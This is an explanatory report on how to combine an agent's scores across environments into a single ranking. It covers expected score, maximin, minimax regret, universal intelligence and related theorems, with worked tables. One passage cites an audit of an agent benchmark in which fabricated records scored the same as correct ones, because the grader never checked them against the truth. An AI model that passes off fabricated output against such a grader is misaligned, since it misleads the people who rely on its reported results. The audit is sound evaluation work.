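# Fitness functions for agents: expected score, worst case and geometric average

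## What a fitness function for an agent is

A fitness function for an agent is a rule that turns all the scores the agent might get into one number, which people then use to rank agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a chess program, a foraging bird, an investor, or a language model that runs errands on a computer. An agent acts without knowing exactly what situation it is in. It does well in some situations and badly in others, and two agents seldom do well in the same ones, so to call one better overall, we have to combine each agent's scores. The usual way is to average them, weighting each by its probability. Combining them in another way often changes which agent ranks first.

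The word "fitness" comes from biology, where it means reproductive success. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) notes that how to average it over time and environments is itself a problem. In this report, fitness means any aggregate measure of success. Engineers adopted the word for programs that improve by selection, in which a computer generates many candidate agents, ranks them, keeps the best, varies those and starts again. *Fitness Function*, a page on agents that play a game against people, gives a typical example. For each human opponent, the designers took the agent's average result against that person and subtracted the person's usual average result. They multiplied the difference by a factor that depended on how many games the person had played, then added up these products for all opponents.

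Selection of this kind needs a single number so that any two candidates can be ranked. According to the documentation of AgileRL, a software library for training agents, some of its algorithms record several fitness values, one for each part of a team of agents. A list of values does not give a ranking, so AgileRL's *Population Utils* replaces the list with its mean. Using the lowest value instead would also rank the candidates, quite possibly in a different order.

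### Agents, environments and scores

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines an agent as a function from everything observed so far to the next action. This function is the agent's policy, and the definition leaves open how the agent chooses its actions; it may reason, or it may look up answers in a table. The paper defines an environment as a situation in which the agent may be placed. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent observes. Running an agent in an environment produces a history of states, and the score is a number assigned to that history. Russell and Subramanian call this score a utility, though decision theorists often reserve that word for a score scaled so that its expected value represents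 preferences between gambles.

Russell and Subramanian treat the score as external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The designer wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams, but the machine need not have any of these as an internal goal.

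Ranking agents then requires deciding how to score a single run and how to combine the scores from all the environments the agent might meet. Most of the dispute about fitness functions concerns how to combine scores, but a bad scoring method can spoil a ranking before any scores are combined. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a test in which an AI agent has to download records from a mock data service that injects faults and duplicates, clean them and submit the result. The original scoring program checked the form of the submission and its agreement with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones. A fabricated set of records and the correct set both scored 0.987. Neither averaging nor taking the worst case can separate two runs that have the same score.

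A fitness function also depends on the units it uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of interactive environments, each divided into levels. The designers compare the number of actions an AI system takes with the number humans take on each level, and only then aggregate the results. In one environment, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. If the designers had counted actions over the whole environment, five wasted actions on level six, about ten percent of what that level takes, would have outweighed anything that happened on level one.

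*1GC-7RC* (2026) tests AI agents on seven research tasks that have different metrics. To make the tasks comparable, it divides the improvement over a baseline by the baseline itself. Where lower is better, as with an error rate, the improvement cannot exceed 100 percent. Where higher is better, there is no such limit, and a rise in accuracy from 10 to 40 percent would count as an improvement of 300 percent. A plain average over all seven tasks can therefore depend heavily on the tasks where higher is better.

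### Three agents in four environments

Suppose that there are four equally likely environments and three agents, and that each agent always gets the same score in the same environment.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent A | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Agent B | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Agent C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

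The probabilities in the top row are the weights, also called a prior. The expected score is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability, and agent A has the highest. The geometric average is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its probability, and agent B has the highest. Under maximin, the best agent is the one whose lowest score is highest, which is C. People who use different rules can therefore disagree about which agent is best while accepting the same twelve scores and four weights.

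The table also shows that how we score agents and how we combine their scores are not quite independent. If we replace every score with its logarithm, the agents stay in the same order in each environment, and C still has the highest minimum, since no rescaling that preserves order can change that. But B overtakes A on the average. So someone who objects to ranking by the average may really be objecting to the scale of the scores.

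### Luck, and differences between environments

In the table an agent's score changes only when the environment does. Real agents also have good and bad luck within one environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, keep these two sources of variation apart by writing performance as an average inside an average:

V = E[ E[ score | environment ] ]

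The inner average is over chance outcomes in a fixed environment. The outer average is over the environments the designer thinks possible, with weights that express the designer's uncertainty. In this model, the designer is also uncertain about the score itself, because a designer who has had almost no time to write down their preferences does not yet know which formula represents those preferences.

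The nesting doesn't affect the expected score, because an average of averages, with the right weights, equals the average over all runs. But it can change which agent has the better worst case, even when the agents and the source of chance stay the same. Suppose an agent scores 0 if a fair coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails, while agent C scores its usual 7 either way. If the coin flip is treated as luck within one environment, the agent averages 10 there and beats C. If heads and tails are treated as two environments, the agent's worst score is 0 and C wins.

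Russell and Subramanian avoid this by making their environments deterministic, so that all variation lies between environments. This is always possible, because we can treat each possible run of luck as a separate environment. Doing so is harmless if we take an expectation, but if we take a minimum, we are guarding against bad luck as well as bad environments.

People who run benchmarks make this decision when they choose how to combine scores from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a simulated run. *1GC-7RC* averages the repeated runs within each task and then averages over the tasks. It also reports a version that uses each agent's single best score on a task, but treats the mean as a more reliable guide to expected performance in practice. Zhang and colleagues looked at the worst runs. They left the models to handle faults themselves and scored the submitted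 records against the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o came fifth by mean but scored 0.00 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787. These minimums depend on the number of seeds, since running more can lower a minimum but never raise it.

### When nobody knows the weights

The table gives the weights, but often they are not given, and decision analysts have separate words for the two cases. In *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, "risk" means you can attach quantitative likelihoods to the outcomes, and "uncertainty" means you can't necessarily do so. A casino faces risk, while the designer of a household robot for homes nobody has surveyed mostly faces uncertainty.

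One response is to supply weights anyway. They may come from the designer's own beliefs, or from Laplace's rule that under complete uncertainty all outcomes count as equally likely. The alternative is a fitness function that does without weights. Maximin needs only the lowest score, and so it selects C in the table whatever the four probabilities are. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an axiomatic study of criteria for such problems, which means comparing them by the general conditions they satisfy. (Nature, in this literature, is an opponent with no aims of its own.)

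The result of Laplace's rule depends on how one counts environments, even though the rule looks neutral. Suppose environment 1 is divided into ten environments that differ only in a detail that affects no score. With equal weights on all thirteen environments, A's scores add up to 94 and B's to 96, so the expected score ranks B first, although only the description of environment 1 has changed. The problem is worse when there are infinitely many possible environments, since equal weights then cannot add up to one. A common response in the theory of machine intelligence is to favour simple environments, halving the weight for each additional bit in an environment's shortest description. This removes the arbitrary count but adds an assumption about what the world is like.

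### How theorists have combined the scores

Russell and Subramanian combine by expectation. If a designer has a set of environments **E** with probabilities p, the value of a policy f over the whole set is

V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(f, E)

where V(f, E) is the score of f in the single environment E. They do not argue for the sum at this point. They take it from decision theory, which has its own axioms for expected utility. What they do argue about is which agents should compete. A perfectly rational agent has the policy with the highest value of all, but no real machine can usually work out the best action before the next observation arrives. They therefore keep the fitness function and narrow the field to the programs that a given machine can run. For chess against a population of grandmasters, on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, the best agent is whichever program of that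 size has the highest expected performance. The same fitness function can serve for quite different sets of candidates.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, combine in another way. They ask what an agent must have learned about its environment if it can achieve many different goals there, so goals play the part that environments play in the table. Within one goal they average over luck, and the score is the probability of success. Across goals they require a minimum. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a stated complexity,

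probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable probability of success

If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80 percent of the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. An agent that falls short on even one goal is not competent. If an agent meets this standard, its policy provably determines an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions, with a limit on the error for each possible transition between states.

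*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from average regret. Regret is the best available score minus the agent's score, expressed as a share of the best available score, and it is averaged over a family of test goals. An agent that is perfect on 99 test goals and never achieves the hundredth has an average regret of one percent. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the smallest δ that fits this agent is 1, and any agent meets that requirement. (Their proof uses only a small subset of goals, so a failure outside that subset would not affect it.) Nayebi's theorem does cover the agent, but its conclusion is weaker because it limits only the average error over transitions, and the agent may be badly wrong about a few of them. Someone worried about one particular dangerous transition would want the stricter assumption of Richens and colleagues.

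Both results bear on the agent structure problem, which is whether a policy that does well across many environments must contain the parts one expects in an agent, such as a model of the world and a planner. The proposed method is to run every policy in every environment, discard those whose performance is too low, and examine what remains. Performance is written perf(π, t), a single number for the policy π after t steps in all the environments. The most natural choice for perf is expected utility, which requires a utility function over states and probabilities over environments. The problem as posed leaves perf unspecified, since an ordering of states from worse to better may be enough.

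The choice of fitness function affects which agents are selected. John Wentworth's essay *Selection Theorems* gives that name to results about the types of agent that natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability will select in some broad class of environments. The selected agents need not be pursuing the measure themselves, since a policy can pass a test of expected utility through habits that don't look like maximising anything.

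### Better everywhere must not rank lower

A fitness function should not rank agent X below agent Y if X scores at least as high as Y in every environment and higher in at least one. Whichever environment turned out to be the real one, nobody would have reason to wish they had used Y. Anyone who still prefers Y must care about something the scores leave out, and the fix is to change how runs are scored.

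If we add an agent D to the table, with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8, the expected score and the geometric average both rank D above C. Maximin ranks them equal because each has a lowest score of 7, so the condition requires only that D not rank lower. A stricter version, requiring D to rank higher, would exclude maximin as it stands. A weaker version could apply only where every one of X's scores is higher than every one of Y's, but it would not cover C and D. The middle version still rules out certain penalties for variance, because an extra success in one environment also spreads the scores out. Where luck affects the scores, the condition must also specify whether "higher" means higher on average within the environment or higher on every run.

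The condition does not rank any of the original three agents above another. B beats A in environments 1 and 2 but loses to it in environment 4. C beats both of them in environment 1 but loses to both in environments 3 and 4. Ranking the three requires a further argument about how much a high score in one environment should make up for a low score in another.

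## The case for the expected score

With equal weights, the expected scores of the three agents in the table are:

A: (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 21.25

B: (4 + 8 + 16 + 32) / 4 = 15

C: (7 + 7 + 7 + 7) / 4 = 7

A comes first by a wide margin, although it does worse than B in two environments and better in only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the arguments for ranking by expected value into two kinds. Representation theorems start from conditions on a person's preferences, and long-run arguments start from what happens when someone repeats a gamble many times. Statisticians have another argument, based on the idea that nobody should choose an agent that another agent beats in every environment.

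### Preferences between gambles

Choosing an agent for an unknown environment amounts to choosing a gamble. Someone who picks A takes an equal chance of scoring 1, 4, 16 or 64. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
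- Continuity: if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between Y and a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Independence: the person prefers X to Y exactly when they prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.

Such a person ranks gambles as if by the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The proof builds these numbers from the person's choices. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Replacing each outcome in a more complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble between best and worst produces a single gamble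 between those two outcomes. Its chance of giving the best outcome equals the original gamble's expected utility, and the person prefers whichever gamble makes this chance larger.

In the table the scores run from 1 to 64. A designer might be indifferent between a certain 16 and a gamble with a 24 percent chance of 64 and otherwise 1. If the designer's other answers fit the same pattern, utility rises in a straight line with the score, and A ranks first. Another designer might give up a certain 16 only for a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 64 and otherwise 1. If this designer's other answers also follow the logarithm of the score, the expected utilities are 0.50 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.47 for C, so B ranks first. Both designers satisfy all four axioms. The theorem supports ranking by expected utility, and it supports averaging raw scores only if the scores are already utilities. Von Neumann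 and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may legitimately take.

Any fitness function gives each agent a number, so its ranking is always complete (any two agents can be compared) and transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). The theorem's argument against rival fitness functions therefore depends on its other two axioms, continuity and independence.

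Yudkowsky and alexei write in *Expected utility agent* that famous theorems suggest that anyone who can't be viewed as maximising some expected utility must be going in circles, making bad bets or harming themselves in some other way. Harwood defends a rival rule in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, but notes that each axiom of expected utility theory can be justified by a "money pump", a series of trades that exploits anyone who violates it. Someone violates the independence axiom if, for example, they prefer X to Y but prefer an even mixture of Y and Z to an even mixture of X and Z. Suppose they hold the mixture with X and pay a small fee to swap it for the mixture with Y. A coin toss then decides whether they get Y or Z. If they get Y, they pay again to swap it for X. Either way, they end up with what the original mixture would have given them, less the fees.

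The essay *Complete Class* objects that this kind of argument uses imagined trades to justify rules for real decisions. The argument also assumes that the victim doesn't notice what is happening, since someone who saw the second swap coming could refuse the first.

### Adding up over many runs

Suppose a company installs a robot in each of a thousand homes, and each home is independently and with equal probability one of the four environments. The scores will add up to about 21,250 with agent A, about 15,000 with B and exactly 7,000 with C. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average score per run gets close to the expected score as the number of independent runs grows. A is also more likely to outscore B in total when there are more runs. It trails B half the time in a single run, about 6 percent of the time over ten runs, and almost never over a hundred.

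In Harwood's version of this argument, either many people each take the gamble once and share the proceeds, or one person takes it repeatedly. The expected value is the right guide for the person who repeats it if the stakes stay the same each time, so that the results are added together. If each result instead multiplies what the person already has, a different average describes the long run. The proof also assumes that wealth can fall below zero without making the person irreversibly bankrupt. An agent that a single bad run would put out of service doesn't meet that condition, because it would never collect the later scores.

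The thousand homes must also differ independently. If they are all the same kind of home and nobody knows which kind, agent A's total will be 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000, with equal probability. Adding another thousand homes doubles each total but doesn't change the odds. Repetition averages out luck within an environment, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about what the environment is. Designers often worry most about that uncertainty.

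Harwood defends the expected value by replying that neither the crowd nor the repetition has to be real, since both are ways to get an idea of a gamble's general tendencies. But a person who will run an agent once has no assurance of a score near 21.25, which A doesn't get in any of the four environments. The long-run argument is strong for people who really will add up many independent results, such as the company above, and it weakens as the number of results falls.

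### Undominated agents

One agent dominates another if it scores at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one, as agent D does compared with agent C. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that researchers essentially agree on discarding dominated options if finding them takes no effort. The statistician Abraham Wald connected this rule to expected scores in his complete class theorem, which Shaw (2019) states in *Statistical Inference* for problems with finitely many environments and finitely many possible observations. Applied to agents, the theorem means that an agent is undominated if and only if it has the highest expected score under some set of positive weights.

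Each agent in the table is best under some set of weights. A is best under equal weights. With all the weight on environment 2, B is best, because it scores 8 there against 7 for C and 4 for A. With all the weight on environment 1, C is best with 7. The theorem requires at least a little weight on every environment, but 97 percent on the favoured environment and 1 percent on each of the others gives the same winners. Without this requirement, all the weight could go on environment 1, and C would tie with D, which dominates it.

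For one half of the proof, suppose an agent has the highest expected score under weights that are all positive. An agent that dominated it would score higher in at least one environment and lower in none, so its expected score would be higher, which is a contradiction.

The other half of the theorem requires random choice. *Complete Class* gives an example with two environments and three options, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), where each pair lists the scores in the two environments. Neither of the other options dominates (2, 2), yet no weights make it best, because one of the others always has an expected score of at least 5.5. The theorem still holds because a chooser may also toss a coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1), which averages 5.5 in both environments and so dominates (2, 2). Once we allow all such mixtures, the achievable points form a solid shape without dents. For an undominated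 option, the region of points that would improve on it doesn't overlap this shape, so a straight line (or, with more environments, a flat surface) separates the two, and its slope gives the weights that make the option best.

The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, so it can't be used on its own to rank A, B and C. Dominitz and Manski think the chooser should discard dominated options and then pick among the rest in some reasonable way. They consider maximin and minimax regret no less reasonable than averaging with subjective weights.

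Defenders of the expected score can answer by considering several choices together. Suppose an agent F has A's scores in reverse: 64, 16, 4 and 1. A cautious person might choose C over A, and also C over F. Each choice makes sense under some weights, but no single set of weights supports both. If a coin toss decides whether the person chooses between C and A after heads or between C and F after tails, always choosing C gives 7 in each environment. This plan is dominated by choosing A after heads and F after tails, which gives averages of 32.5, 10, 10 and 32.5.

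This reply depends on averaging over the coin. The cautious person can object that heads in environment 1 is a separate situation, in which the supposedly better plan scores 1. The basic theorem also depends on averaging, since it averages over luck within each environment before comparing environments. *Complete Class* concedes that mixtures described by probabilities are central to the argument, and it sketches a version that makes the coin tosses part of the environments instead. It also warns that the argument is weaker when the sets involved are unbounded. It still prefers this argument to money pumps, because here someone who chooses badly is offered something better, whereas in a money pump they are punished in an invented game.

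### Mixing two agents

Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run and then behaves as A for the whole run if it lands heads, or as B if it lands tails. Its expected scores in the four environments are 2.5, 6, 16 and 48, and its overall expected score is 18.125, exactly midway between A's and B's. The same holds for any number of agents and any probabilities w of choosing them:

V(mixture) = w₁V(agent 1) + w₂V(agent 2) + … + wₙV(agent n)

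Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, proved this in a setting where it isn't obvious. They treat an agent as a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action, so it has no memory in which to store the result of a coin toss. Their mixture instead gives each action the probability that an onlooker would give it. The onlooker knows that one of the original agents is acting but not which one, starts with the weights as probabilities, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every action. This mixture performs exactly as the coin-tossing agent would.

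The equation has practical advantages. Alexander and colleagues point out that someone who combines several agents in this way need not worry that their weaknesses will compound, at least as measured by expected performance. A designer who wants the highest expected score can also ignore randomised agents, since a mixture never scores above its best member. The expected score also automatically satisfies independence. For example, A beats B by 6.25, so an even mixture of A and C beats an even mixture of B and C by half that.

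Someone who mixes agents to hedge may see this as a defect. The even mixture of (1, 10) and (10, 1) guarantees an average of 5.5 in either environment, while each option alone risks a 1. If the environments are weighted equally, all three have an expected score of 5.5, so hedging doesn't raise the expected score.

### A score over every computable environment

The most ambitious expected score is a proposed definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

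Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Legg and Hutter choose these weights, which halve with each extra bit, to express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that guess as people do here score higher under the formula. A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which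 has a long description and therefore little weight.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each one, asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says it then. A dim player who never saw the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter want the sensible player to rank higher, because a good measure should reward sound inference on average even if it sometimes leads to disaster. In their sum, the shooting lowers the player's score only as much as that one environment's weight allows, whereas under maximin it could decide the ranking.

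The weights depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Suppose the shortest descriptions of environments 1 to 4 in the table take one, two, three and four bits. The weighted sums are then 7.5 for A, 8 for B and about 6.6 for C, so B leads. On a machine that reverses these lengths, A leads with about 36.6 against 21.25 for B. (Dividing every score by 64 to respect the cap on rewards would change neither order.)

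Legg and Hutter knew of this problem. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor when the machines are simple. But even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a much more damaging result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible value of Υ. AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is measured with weights from a different machine, and any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum under suitable weights.

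For the simpler task of predicting a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI can have no such guarantee. One could accept only machines that a reference machine can simulate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

Dominitz and Manski object to the weights for another reason. They welcome the idea of judging an agent by its decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely, and they observe that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature. These criticisms concern only the weights, but the value of an expected score depends on them. Alexander and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, any measure of this kind equals, up to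 a constant factor, performance in one particular environment determined by the weights, so a ranking of agents by general ability is also a ranking by performance in that environment.

### One rare, huge score

Environment 4 contributes 16 of the 21.25 points in A's expected score. If A scored less than 39 there instead of 64, B would rank first. If the other three environments stay equally likely, A leads B as long as environment 4 has a probability above about 7 percent. If A scored 6,400 there, a probability of about 1 in 2,700 would be enough. With a large enough prize, the order of two agents depends on whether some remote possibility has a probability of one in a million or one in ten million, and people can rarely tell which.

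The extreme case is the St. Petersburg gamble, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (2001) describes as follows. Someone flips a fair coin until it comes up tails, and if this takes n flips the prize is 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

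The sum is infinite, yet the player has a 50% chance of winning no more than $2 and a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. A person who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, and the current edition of the entry calls it absurd to claim that a rational agent should pay even millions. An agent that found this gamble in just one environment, however improbable, would outrank every agent with a finite expected score. The long-run argument does not help, because the average winnings never settle near a finite figure.

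In a reply published in 1738, Daniel Bernoulli argued that people should average utility instead of money, and that utility is concave, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. He used the logarithm. If we apply it to the prize alone, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed $4. The 2001 entry notes that some critics find this scale implausible, since going from $2 to $4 adds as much utility as going from $512 to $1,024. A worse problem is that the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. The same edition gives a version with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on, doubling the exponent each time, for which the expected logarithm is infinite.

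The mathematician Karl Menger concluded in 1934 that concavity is not enough and that utility must also have an upper limit, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. A limit removes the paradox even when the game pays directly in utility, because no outcome can then be good enough to serve as the later prizes. A version of the game with enormous losses instead of prizes requires a lower limit as well. These limits need not be arbitrary, since Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences, imply that utility is bounded. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward has a similar effect, because no environment can add more to an agent's score than its own weight.

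When scores have a limit, even an enormous further gain near it is worth less than a slight reduction in risk, and some people will think that wrong when the gain consists of lives saved. Someone must also decide where to set the limit. If we cut off every score in the table at some maximum and keep equal weights, A ranks first when the maximum is above 39, B when it is between 8 and 39, and C when it is between 4 and 8.

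## The case for the worst case: maximin, minimax and minimax regret

An expected score is only as reliable as the weights used to calculate it. Someone who has no weights, or doesn't trust the ones they have, can instead compare each agent's worst result and choose the agent whose worst result is least bad. The worst result can be either the lowest score or the score that falls furthest behind what another agent would have achieved. In the table, the first definition favours agent C and the second favours agent A.

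### Three names for two rules

Maximin ranks agents only by their lowest scores, which are 1 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so C comes first. Minimax selects the agent whose largest loss is smallest. If loss is the negative of score, the two rules always select the same agent. Statisticians usually work with losses, so they prefer the name minimax. *Minimax statistical procedure*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines a procedure as optimal in this sense if it minimises the maximal risk, where risk is the expected loss in one fixed environment.

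Minimax regret is a different rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 as an improvement on maximin. An agent's regret in an environment is the best score available there minus the agent's own score. The best scores in the four environments are 7, 8, 16 and 64, which gives these regrets:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
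| Agent A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Agent C | 0 | 1 | 9 | 57 | 57 |

A ranks first and C, the winner under maximin, ranks last. C is guaranteed to score 7. A may score as low as 1, but it never finishes more than 6 points behind the best of the three agents.

The names are easy to confuse because people measure loss from different starting points. In an example in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), a statistician must decide which of two hypotheses is true, and loses 1 for a wrong decision and nothing for a right one. The best available loss is 0 in both environments, so loss equals regret, and minimax and minimax regret are the same rule. The two rules can differ when the best available result varies between environments, as it does in the table.

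Regret also makes no difference to anyone who averages. For any fixed weights,

expected regret = expected best score − expected score

With equal weights, the expected best score in the table is 23.75, so the expected regrets are 2.5 for A, 8.75 for B and 16.75 for C. Since 23.75 is the same for every agent, the agent with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected score. Savage's rule differs from the expected score only because it uses each agent's largest regret instead of the average.

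### Opponents and Nature

In Wald's typical problem, a buyer must accept or reject a shipment of manufactured items. The buyer can't afford to test them all and doesn't know what share are defective. How well an inspection plan works depends on that share. If the buyer had probabilities for the possible shares, the best plan would be the one with the lowest average loss. Wald held that in many statistical problems we can't assume such probabilities exist, and that where they do, the experimenter usually doesn't know them. In those conditions he thought minimising the largest risk was, in general, a reasonable solution. He also had a mathematical motive, since minimax theory helped him prove his results on complete classes.

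Wald first outlined this approach in 1939. By 1945 he had recognised that it has the form of a game John von Neumann had analysed, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter chooses a way of deciding, Nature chooses the environment, and neither knows the other's choice. Wald acknowledged that although the experimenter wants to reduce the risk, we can hardly say that Nature wants to increase it. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, because the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen.

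The argument is much better when there really is an opponent. Suppose the three agents are programs that guard a building, the environments are four ways of breaking in, and burglars study the program before they choose a way in. A will then score 1, B will score 4 and C will score 7, so C is clearly the right program to install. A defender of the expected score will also choose C, because the probability of each environment now depends on which agent the designer installs, and with the correct probabilities the expected scores are also 1, 4 and 7.

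So the two sides disagree only about environments that nobody selects to hurt the agent. In a game between two people, each player has a reason to be cautious, because cautious play is the best reply to the other's cautious play. A farmer facing the weather has no such reason, so Wald's argument there has to rest entirely on the lack of probabilities.

### Why a coin toss can help

Suppose agent A scores 10 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and agent B scores the reverse. Each has a minimum score of 0. A designer who tosses a fair coin to decide which agent to run expects a score of 5 in either environment. Choosing at random therefore gives a higher minimum expected score than always running the same agent.

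Whether the coin helps against an opponent depends on what the opponent knows. In one version of the game in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Minimax Procedures*, Nature chooses probabilities for the environments after learning the statistician's procedure. The coin still helps if Nature knows that the designer will toss it but not how it will land. An opponent who sees it land can choose environment 2 after heads and environment 1 after tails, so the designer always scores 0.

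Now let the opponent move first, by announcing weights for the two environments. If environment 1 gets more than half the weight, the designer runs the first agent and expects more than 5. If it gets less than half, the designer runs the second agent and again expects more than 5. The opponent does best with equal weights, which hold the designer to 5, exactly what the designer could guarantee by moving first. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always agree when there are finitely many agents and environments:

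max over mixtures [ min over environments (expected score) ] = min over weights [ max over agents (expected score) ]

This is the minimax theorem, and the weights that give the minimum on the right are called the least favourable weights. The theorem implies that any mixture that is best under maximin also has the highest possible expected score under these weights.

The least favourable weights need not be equal. If one agent scores 10 and 2 in two environments, and another scores 4 and 6, running the first agent one time in five and the second otherwise gives an expected score of 5.2 in each environment. The least favourable weights are 40 percent and 60 percent, under which each agent by itself also has an expected score of 5.2. The weights alone therefore don't show that the designer should mix, and running only the second agent would risk a score of 4. Wald's test takes a set of weights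 and a choice that is best under them, and compares the choice's largest expected loss in any environment with its average loss under the weights. If the two are equal, the choice is minimax and the weights are least favourable. The mixture passes this test, but neither agent passes it alone.

Often the only way to find a minimax rule is to compute the least favourable weights first, and then the best rule for those weights (Delatte, 2024). Someone who turns to minimax because they have no weights may thus have to work some out anyway, though they needn't believe them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution*, people in practice usually look for a decision that protects them against the largest loss, rather than taking these weights as their guide.

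A critic can still use the weights to see which environments maximin protects against. In the table, putting all the weight on environment 1 is least favourable, because no agent scores more than 7 there and C scores 7 everywhere. A designer who follows maximin therefore chooses as they would if they were certain of environment 1.

In a more realistic example, the buyer tests 100 items from a very large shipment to estimate the share that are defective, and the loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the number of defective items found, divided by 100. The minimax estimate adds 5 to that number and divides by 110, so a buyer who found two defective items would put the share at 6.4 percent. The minimax estimate's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 4.5 percentage points whatever the true share is. The obvious estimate has a typical error of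 5 points if half the items are defective, but only 1.4 points if 2 percent are. The least favourable weights cluster around one half, so the minimax estimate is slightly better when about half the items are defective and much worse when few are. Anyone who knows that most factories produce few defective items should prefer the obvious estimate, even if they can't state exact probabilities for the possible shares.

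### What each rule overlooks

Maximin ranks agents only by their lowest score. C would still rank first if A's score in environment 4 rose from 64 to 64 million and C's score fell to 4.01 everywhere. If we added a fifth environment in which every agent scores 0, maximin would rank all three equal. Breaking ties by the second-lowest score would put C back in first place, but A's 64 million would still have no effect on the ranking.

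A hopeless environment doesn't affect minimax regret, because every agent's regret there is 0. But a single environment can still determine the ranking. Suppose an agent scores 10 in three environments and 0 in the fourth, while its rival scores 0 in those three and 10.1 in the fourth. The first agent's largest regret is 10.1 and the rival's is 10, so the rival wins. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. He also questioned whether differences in utility measure regret at all, since nobody had shown that falling from 5 to 3 is as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9.

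The second doubt affects the result in the table. If we measure an agent's shortfall as a share of the best available score, A gets only a seventh of the best score in environment 1, and C gets about a ninth in environment 4. B always gets at least half, so it now has the smallest worst shortfall. Richens and colleagues measure shortfall this way in their standard of competence.

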